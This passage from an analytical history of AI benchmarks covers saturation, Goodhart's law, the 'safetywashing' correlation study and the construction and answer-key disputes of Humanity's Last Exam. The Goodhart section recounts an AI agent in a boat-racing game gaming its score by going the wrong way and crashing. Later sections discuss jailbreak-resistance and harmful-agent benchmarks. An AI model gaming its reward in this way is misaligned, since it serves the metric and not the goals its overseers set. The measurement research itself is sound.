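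An index near 1 means the top five models are too close to separate, and one near 0 means the test still ranks them clearly. To prevent a few huge tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root when they estimated the standard error. For example, suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. Their method treats the test as if it had 100 questions, which gives an R of about 0.45 and an index of 0.82, or "high" saturation. With the true number of questions, R is 4.5 and the index is practically zero.

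When they recalculated with the true numbers, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29. They also found that keeping test questions secret did not prevent saturation, but this finding is tentative because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### Goodhart's law and other objections

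The best-known objection is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Unsolved Problems* illustrates it with a story about a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed the snakes. The paper also describes an AI agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race.

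Researchers can game a benchmark, as they may have done when they trained classifiers on distortions resembling those in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged this danger and suggested building tests with many kinds of variety. For example, mathematics problems written by people differ in many ways, whereas a program that only changes the numbers in a template can generate endless problems that are all essentially the same. Hendrycks and Woodside also hoped that reviewers would notice when a method merely exploits a quirk of the test, and expected researchers to build new tests as old ones were solved.

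Another reply draws on the history of benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that statisticians recommended locking test data away, while machine learning researchers put it online for everyone to use. It says benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says it is unclear why rankings should remain reliable after so much reuse of the test data.

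A ranking can stay accurate if every model's score is inflated by about the same amount, but contamination can affect models very unequally, as it did with Qwen and Llama models on MATH-500. The good record of older image benchmarks therefore offers only limited reassurance about language models trained on much of the web.

Critics also object to claims that a benchmark measures general ability. Koch and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Deborah Raji and co-authors, note that it is unclear what makes a dataset suitable as a general-purpose test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that scientists now use benchmarks to justify claims that the benchmarks were not designed to support.

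A narrow benchmark can influence research. DARPA's competition measured only how many words a system transcribed correctly, and it still changed the field. But Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to report one overall number makes it easier to exaggerate results, as when Google used a single MMLU average to announce that Gemini had outperformed human experts.

The choice of tasks can also determine which method scores highest. *Position* (2026) credits Dehghani and co-authors with showing in 2021 that whether a method looks better often depends more on the test set than on the method, a problem they called the "benchmark lottery". Suppose two methods get these scores on four tasks.

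| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Average without task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 65 | 45 | 63.8 | 61.7 |

Which of two methods scores higher can depend on whether the benchmark includes a particular task. If researchers then build on the winner, an arbitrary decision by the benchmark's makers can influence years of work. Testing methods on several benchmarks, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with image classifiers in 2020, helps. Reporting a separate score for each task also helps, but it makes the benchmark less convenient.

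Safety benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found significant shortcomings. They recommend that test makers work out what they can and cannot measure, and use measurement theory to connect scores with real-world goals. The shortcomings are a particular problem for Hendrycks's argument, because if a safety score does not track safety, attracting more researchers to it could waste their effort and create false confidence.

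### Attention, progress and record-keeping

When people say a benchmark was influential, they may mean that it led researchers to choose a problem, that it helped them solve the problem sooner, or that it only recorded improvements that would have happened anyway. These effects can occur separately. For example, hundreds of researchers might work on a problem without making progress, while models built for other purposes steadily improve on it.

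A researcher could show that a benchmark directed attention by counting papers on its subject before and after its release and comparing the change with the change for a similar subject that had no new benchmark. Researchers may have ignored the half of Ott and colleagues' benchmarks with few results because their subjects were less promising, so those benchmarks are not a reliable comparison group.

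A benchmark that disappears for reasons unrelated to its scientific interest would provide better evidence. One candidate is MS-Celeb-1M, a popular face recognition dataset whose creators withdrew it after a privacy controversy. If researchers moved to other face datasets, they did not need that one to keep working on face recognition.

Showing that a benchmark caused progress requires evidence that researchers developed methods for it, that those methods worked on new tests of the same ability, and that later systems would do worse without them. AugMix and DeepAugment meet part of this standard because they also helped on ImageNet-R, but bigger models and broader training data later contributed more to progress.

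One way to check whether a benchmark only recorded progress is to run it on older models, whose developers could not have aimed at it. If scores were already rising with each generation of models and kept rising at the same pace after the benchmark was published, it probably changed little.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper plots the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers against their ability to detect anomalies. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, so some progress on anomaly detection would have come without anyone working on it. Some methods did better than this trend, which is good evidence that targeted research also helped, though not that researchers needed a benchmark to do it.

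An experiment could give a clearer answer. A funder with more good benchmark proposals than it could afford might choose among them by lottery, then compare research on the chosen subjects with research on the rest. Neither Koch's studies nor Ott's made such a comparison, so the evidence for the whole argument is still a set of suggestive cases.

Those cases suggest that a new benchmark is most likely to make a difference on problems that few people already have reason to work on. AI companies already wanted models with more of the knowledge and reasoning ability that MMLU and MATH measure. Far fewer people had a commercial reason in 2016 to work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to favour neglected problems, because extra work on a crowded one adds less. By that standard, their theory better supports measuring neglected safety problems than measuring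 general ability. A benchmark of general ability that did influence research would push it towards more capable models.

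## 2024: checking whether a safety benchmark measures safety or general capability

A benchmark described as measuring safety may actually measure general capability. Suppose a benchmark consists of questions about whether popular beliefs are true. If a developer trains a larger model on more text, the model will score higher because it has learned more facts, and the developer can announce progress on truthfulness without having done any safety research.

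Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety. People had long argued about which safety topics are separate from capability, and the paper lists plausible arguments on both sides. For example, a very intelligent system might never fall for a simple trick, but optical illusions still fool intelligent people. Ren and colleagues thought such arguments had a poor record and proposed a measurement instead.

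### How the test works

The method starts with a table of models' benchmark scores. This invented example has four models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | −1.70 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 30% | −0.32 | 70% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 20% | −0.06 | 65% | 40% |
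| D | 70% | 60% | 2.08 | 80% | 60% |

To put the capability tests on one scale, the researcher subtracts the test's average from each score and divides by the test's standard deviation. Model D's 70% in knowledge becomes (70 − 55) / 11.2 = 1.34, and its 60% in mathematics becomes (60 − 30) / 18.7 = 1.60.

She then calculates the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the two columns that varies most from model to model when the squared weights add up to 1. For two tests whose scores tend to rise together, both weights are always 0.707, so D's capability score is 0.707 × (1.34 + 1.60) = 2.08. With more tests, those most correlated with the others get more weight. Here the first component explains 92% of the variance in the standardised scores, so combining the two tests into one number loses little information.

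Finally, she compares the capability score with each safety test using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated:

Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of models

The ethics quiz ranks the four models in the same order as general capability, except that B and C are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For the test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the squared differences add up to 10 and the correlation is 0. A more capable model would probably do better on the ethics quiz without any safety work, but not on the jailbreak test. Four models are far too few to be sure, though, because a random ranking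 would give a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. Their capability score combined 12 tests, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K. The first principal component of the test results explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. It also correlated closely with the computing power used in training (0.96 for base models).

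### Which safety scores rise with capability

The next table shows some of the correlations for chat models. Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary, so a positive correlation always means that more capable models looked safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
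| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
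| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 |

To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues noted that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. Pairs of their capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68. They treated anything below 0.4 as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with capability.

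ETHICS correlated with the capability score about as strongly as MMLU did (0.83) and more strongly than MATH did (0.62), even though MMLU and MATH are part of that score. The low correlations are less certain, because two unrelated rankings of 26 models would have a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 in 95% of cases. Eight of the 26 models also came from a single family, Qwen 1.5, so they were not independent.

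The bias results can depend heavily on the choice of models and tests. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Ren and colleagues used 22 chat models and a slightly different set of capability tests, and the correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions was 0.29, compared with −0.37 in the other version. They also counted GPQA as a capability test in the NeurIPS version but examined it as a safety benchmark in the other.

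Two measures of calibration can differ in how much they depend on accuracy. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has no calibration error, and neither does one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The Brier score is another common measure, and lower is better. The first model's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the second's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 because it is more accurate. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for low calibration error.

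The group also tested Hendrycks's own benchmarks, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, the set of misleading photographs. Scores on ImageNet-A had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, though the group thought ImageNet-A might have measured something distinct in earlier models.

Among CAIS's safety benchmarks, HarmBench does well on this test. More capable chat models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so greater capability alone is unlikely to fix the problem. MACHIAVELLI's result is harder to interpret because its scores barely differed between models. WMDP is a knowledge test on which a higher mark counts as less safe, so its strong negative correlation with capability is expected. MASK came later and follows the paper's advice by scoring honesty separately from accuracy. According to the Center for AI Safety, larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more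 honest. The center now also publishes an index of risky behaviour.

### Recommendations for benchmark makers

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone introducing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to design it so that the correlation is low. They asked developers not to claim safety progress based on scores that rise with capability anyway. Google DeepMind, for example, had reported results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. These questions state the answer in the text, and BBQ includes them for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

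A simpler remedy would be to compare safety methods only on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to this rule. Researchers had already moved away from relative mCE, the ImageNet-C measure that leaves out a model's ordinary errors. Ren and colleagues therefore preferred benchmarks that control for capability by design.

### Objections and replies

In comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), the blogger shash42 argued that the correlations describe the history of AI more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so that training might explain their higher safety scores. Benchmark makers could also lower a correlation by choosing models with strong safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show cause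 and effect, but defended them as a practical first guide to which safety problems will remain as models grow. The results for base models also help answer the objection, because the correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA were still about 0.70 even though base models have not had the later training that makes chat models safer.

Correlations among existing models also don't show what would happen if researchers tried to change a score directly. For example, hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, rises almost in step with capability across models, but the benchmark's creators developed a method that removes much of this knowledge while preserving general ability. Similarly, a new training method might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though the two have usually risen together. A developer could also raise a score that is uncorrelated with capability by training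 on similar questions, without making the model safer. The correlations are therefore better evidence of which scores will rise without safety work than of which scores safety work can change.

Another objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A chatbot that repeats medical misconceptions is dangerous whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that ordinary development will reduce such problems, so safety researchers should spend their limited time and computing power on problems that will persist.

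That argument holds only if capability will improve the property far enough and soon enough, which a rank correlation cannot show. If four models scored 20%, 21%, 22% and 23% on a safety test, in order of capability, the correlation would be 1 and the best model would still fail 77% of the time. The forum user nostalgebraist made the related point that the variation in scores across models matters as well as the correlation, and adamk largely agreed. In the post, adamk and colleagues also acknowledged that a benchmark with a high correlation may fail to capture ways safety could diverge from capability.

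A high correlation can be a sign that safety research has succeeded. Ren and colleagues hope for training methods that make models safer as they become more capable. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models, which suggests that chat training had weakened the tendency of more capable models to comply with them. A benchmark's correlation therefore needs rechecking whenever training methods change.

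Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A test scored by tossing coins would have no correlation with capability, but it would not measure safety. Yu and colleagues call safety scores a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because researchers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the responses to a number. Removing the influence of capability does not correct problems with either step.

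### Later tests of the idea

The largest follow-up partly confirms the 2024 results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to each other. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

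Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for new models, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

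Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format can matter more than its subject. Tests in which a language model grades free-text answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. Format may therefore explain some of the 2024 correlations. TruthfulQA's correlation was 0.81 with multiple-choice questions, but only 0.33 when chat models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged whether they were true. It rose to 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative, which ruled out replies such as "I have no comment". Format can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench also uses a language model as judge and had a correlation of 0.79.

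Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. How often models correctly cleared harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20 models.

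Wang and colleagues also checked whether safety tests agree with each other after adjusting for capability, which they measured with MMLU and GPQA. AgentHarm, which Hendrycks co-wrote, tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. After the adjustment, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those from a separate jailbreak test, although the uncertainty range was 0.17 to 0.97. This agreement suggests that AgentHarm measures something besides general capability, and it is better evidence of that than a low correlation with capability would be. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result does not extend to safety in general. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score of 18 models but was one of the weakest on GPQA, so its safety score may partly reflect incompetence.

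Some benchmark makers now report how closely their safety scores correlate with capability, as Ren and colleagues asked. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. LMArena is an awkward choice because Ren and colleagues had examined the same ranking, under its earlier name, as a benchmark of alignment with human preferences. Its correlation with their capability score was 0.62, so it is a weaker measure of capability than a set of knowledge and reasoning tests.

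Other work suggests that the link between safety scores and general capability varies across benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which covers 26 small language models, found that it depended heavily on how each set of tests was designed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted early signs in several of them that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave.

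Researchers could avoid some of the problems of comparing different models by experimenting on a single model. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes giving one model different personalities and checking whether its safety score changes while its MMLU score stays the same. If so, the safety benchmark is probably measuring something besides capability. This could be the model's tone or its willingness to answer, so researchers would still need to check whether the change in score matches a change in harmful behaviour.

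## 2024 to 2026: Humanity's Last Exam

CAIS built Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI because MMLU and MATH had become too easy for the best models. The exam is not presented as a measure of safety. When Scale AI announced the first results, Hendrycks recalled how quickly models had mastered MATH. He said the new exam contained expert questions that models still could not answer, but that it remained to be seen how long this would last.

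According to two second-hand accounts, the idea came from a conversation with Elon Musk. An overview of the exam by IntuitionLabs attributes it to Musk's remark that existing tests had become "too easy". *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, on systems-analysis.ru, says that he complained the questions were "undergrad level", and that the aim was to find problems "a world-class expert could do". It also says that the project's working title was something like "The Last Stand", and that the organisers wanted a less apocalyptic name that sounded more like an exam.

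On 16 September 2024, CAIS and Scale AI invited specialists around the world to send in their hardest questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

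### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

One accepted question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone embedded near a hummingbird's tail muscles. Its author had to supply the question, a short answer that a program could check (here a number), a written solution, and their name and institution. The rules required original questions with a single clear answer that nobody could find with a quick web search, and excluded matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

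The submission website then tested each question on leading models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 received every question, while o1-mini and o1-preview received only those without images. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same method, called adversarial filtering, to build ImageNet-A.

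Questions that passed went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field. In the first round, one to three reviewers graded each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the questions rated good or outstanding. The numbers in the table come from Phan and colleagues (January 2025) and the organisers' later article in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

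| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts by contributors to stump the models | Over 70,000 |
| Questions that stumped the models | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first round of review | About 6,000 |
| Public questions at release, January 2025 | 3,000 |
| Public questions in the final version, April 2025 | 2,500 |

The organisers also kept a private set of similar questions, to check whether developers had trained or tuned their models on the public ones.

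Two checks after the release reduced the public set to 2,500 questions. Until 21 March 2025, the organisers ran a programme that paid people for reporting serious errors. They also looked for questions that models got right with web search but wrong without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. They replaced some of the deleted questions from a reserve pool. Scores stayed about the same.

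Mathematics makes up 41% of the final version of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. The overall score depends heavily on mathematics, even though the exam covers more than a hundred subjects. About 14% of the questions include an image, and 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options.

### Marking the answers

A model taking the exam must give an explanation, an answer and its confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference answer. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal, and small differences in numerical answers. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the marking consistent, but means that a model with the right answer loses the point if the reference answer is wrong.

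The organisers use the stated confidence to calculate the calibration error. The scoring code sorts the answers by confidence, splits them into groups of about 100, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group:

Calibration error = √(average over the groups of (average confidence − accuracy)²)

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It reports 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 20 right, a gap of 70 points. On the other 100 it reports 20% confidence and gets 10 right, a gap of 10 points. The calibration error is √((70² + 10²) / 2) = 50. A simple average of the gaps would be 40, but squaring them gives more weight to the group in which the model was badly overconfident.

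### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

All the models tested at the release scored below 10%, and they usually expressed high confidence in their answers. The low scores were partly by design, because most of the models had also been used to filter out questions they could answer. GPT-4o still scored 2.7%, although it had failed nearly all the questions before, because models sometimes give a different answer on a second try and can guess on multiple-choice questions. The organisers therefore warned that small changes near zero were not strong evidence of progress.

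DeepSeek-R1's score of 8.5% on the text-only questions is better evidence that the questions were hard, because the model was not used to filter them.

| Model | Date of result | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | Early 2025 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | Early 2025 | 8.5% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | 50 |
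| Gemini 3 Pro (text only, average of five runs) | February 2026 | 40.4% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 |
| Top model on Scale AI's leaderboard | Autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |

The February score comes from Alibaba researchers, and the May score from Wikipedia's article on the exam, which reproduces Scale AI's results. The testers' published methods for all these scores describe a prompt and an automatic judge, but no web search or other tools. Scores from systems that can search the web are not comparable, because they might find the source of an answer or the published answer.

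Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Judging by these results, they were too optimistic by several months, whereas forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the best score is now more than 8 points ahead of the next and has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the exam still separates the leading models.

The fall in calibration error from 89 to 39 may reflect higher accuracy rather than better-judged confidence. Calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error. That limit is 92% for GPT-4o and 94% for the late-2026 leader, so the newer model's average confidence may be just as high, with more of its answers correct.

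Some models are clearly less overconfident. The second model on the leaderboard scored 46.5% with a calibration error of 20, so its average confidence was at most 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding when to trust a model's answer.

The organisers also examined how accuracy changed with the length of a model's output, including its reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. They concluded that more reasoning is not always better. However, models may write more on harder questions, which could also explain the lower accuracy of the longest outputs. Giving a model different reasoning limits on the same questions would be a better test.

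### The dispute over the answer key

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions using human reviewers and AI. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the questions had answers that published research showed to be wrong or misleading. It also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

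The review process made such errors likely. Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines, and the organisers relied on later error reports to catch wrong answers.

The organisers replied in *Nature* with their own figures. They had hired students from leading US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and discussed each objection with the students and the question's author until they agreed. After the first sample, they removed or revised questions across the exam that had similar faults. The second sample gave an estimated "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

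They ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which gave a rate of about 18%. When they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how many questions an expert might object to, but disagree about how many of those objections would remain after a discussion with other experts and the question's author.

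The organisers gave two reasons to distrust an objection from only one reviewer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer, and the others had missed it. Also, some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be right without the options.

They also said that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so reviewers may find little in the literature to confirm the answers. This defence is weaker because, even if it is true, an answer that outsiders can't check is a poor basis for scoring a model. A model may fail such a question because it has sensibly learned the published findings.

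### Why hard questions are more likely to have wrong answers

The filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. It rejects a sound question if a model solves it, but passes a question with a wrong reference answer even when a model solves it, because the model's correct answer is marked wrong.

About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts passed the filter. Suppose 3% of all attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong reference answer, and all of these passed. They would make up 2,100 / 13,000 = 16% of the questions sent to reviewers, about five times their original share. Reviewers would then have to remove most of them to bring the error rate back down to 3%.

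The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models had solved 95% of the 67,900 sound attempts, only about 3,400 of those would have passed, along with the same 2,100 faulty ones, and the share of wrong answers would have been 38%. A harder exam built the same way will need much more careful checking by people, and fewer people will be able to do it.

### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Qwen developer Alibaba, is the most thorough check so far. Outside specialists examined all 2,500 questions, and leading models tried each one eight times to find cases where the models and the answer key strongly disagreed. The team's own experts made the final decisions. When a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections that kept its original purpose.

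They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the knowledge to check them. The share of sound questions may be higher than the 27% accepted unchanged, because many revisions corrected only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring, and an uncertain question may still have a correct answer.

One revised question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token. It asks what share of tokens is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because computer chips can round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the value the theory implies. The original answer may well describe what engineers see in practice, so the question's main fault was perhaps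 that it did not specify whether it meant theory or practice.

They then tested models on the text-only questions in both versions. The last two columns of the table below cover only the questions whose wording or reference answer they had changed.

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
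| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised scores by roughly 8 to 12 points but left these models in the same order. The errors therefore mattered little for ranking the models, but a good deal for claims about how far models are from expert level.

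In the table, GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall. If nothing else affected its score, the changed questions made up 9.95 / 38.0 = 26% of the text-only exam. That is well above the organisers' 15.4%, although some changes only repaired notation or formatting.

Every model in the table did better on the corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole, as the calculation about the filter predicts. If these questions got into the exam because they were faulty rather than hard, they should be easier than the rest once corrected.

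Another possible explanation is that some corrections moved the answer key towards what models tend to say, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions. That would raise scores even where the original answer was right. Specialists who had not seen any model's answers would need to check a sample of the corrections to rule this out.

Faulty questions also make models look more overconfident than they are. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Some answers that had looked like confident mistakes were apparently correct.

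### A rolling exam

The organisers responded to these problems with HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they update with corrections and new questions. The release of 17 September 2026 followed a year of internal checks and outside feedback, and also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. CAIS intends researchers to switch to HLE-Rolling once models approach the highest score that the errors in the original exam allow.

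That point may not be far away. If 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, 30 points above the current leader. If the share is closer to 26%, the gap is about 19 points, and another rise as large as the one since early 2026 would close most of it.

The rolling version goes against Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 advice to avoid frequent updates. Replacing easy questions is especially awkward because it can lower an unchanged model's score. The original exam remains more useful for tracking progress over time, while the rolling version is more useful for judging what a current model can do.

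### From "last exam" to expert-level questions

The *Nature* article appeared in January 2026, after more than six months of peer review. In it, the organisers claimed less than they had in the first version. In January 2025, they said they had designed the exam to be the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". In *Nature* they called it an expert-level benchmark, left "Humanity's Last Exam" out of the title, and referred to the test as HLE.

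The paper "Humanity's Last Exam" said that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with a known, checkable answer, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own or was artificial general intelligence. The paper also expressed hope that the exam would hasten a move towards tests of more open-ended abilities.

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, while the best model on Scale AI's leaderboard still got 45% of the exam wrong. Many of the questions it missed ask for obscure facts, and some have wrong answer keys. A score of 55% therefore doesn't mean that a model is halfway to having a researcher's abilities.

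It is also unclear what score would count as "expert level". A classicist who can translate the exam's Palmyrene inscription would probably fail its algebra questions, so no individual could score well on the whole exam. The organisers did not publish a human baseline such as the expert estimate for MMLU. A reasonable baseline would combine the scores of specialists who each answered only questions from their own field, without seeing the answers.

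Artificial Analysis has moved the full exam to its list of legacy tests. Its index now uses HLE-Diamond, a subset with 500 questions labelled as reasoning and 500 labelled as knowledge. Models answer each question once, without tools. The equal split matters because the full exam mixes the two abilities in whatever proportion the contributors supplied. A model with an excellent memory and one that reasons well could get the same overall score for different reasons.

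Scores on the smaller set are less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 1.6 points on 1,000 questions, compared with 1 point on 2,500. On either half of HLE-Diamond it is about 2.2 points, so small differences in reasoning or knowledge scores may be due to chance.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test named in reference to Humanity's Last Exam. It is meant to measure how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

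The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains a "seed" prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. To pass a family, a model must answer every variation correctly on every repeat.

The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. When every repeat and variation had to be right, they passed 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to Faisal. All five got every prompt right at least once in four tries, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

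Suppose a model answers 97% of prompts correctly and its mistakes fall at random. Passing a family takes 16 correct answers, four for each of four variations, so the model would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did much better, which suggests that their mistakes cluster in certain families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

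These results show that Humanity's Last Exam does not measure consistency. Under standard scoring, a model gets one attempt at each question and full credit for a correct answer, whether or not it would give the same answer again. This is a reasonable way to estimate the average share of questions a model gets right, but it is not enough for deciding whether to let the model do a job in which one mistake in fifty would be too many.

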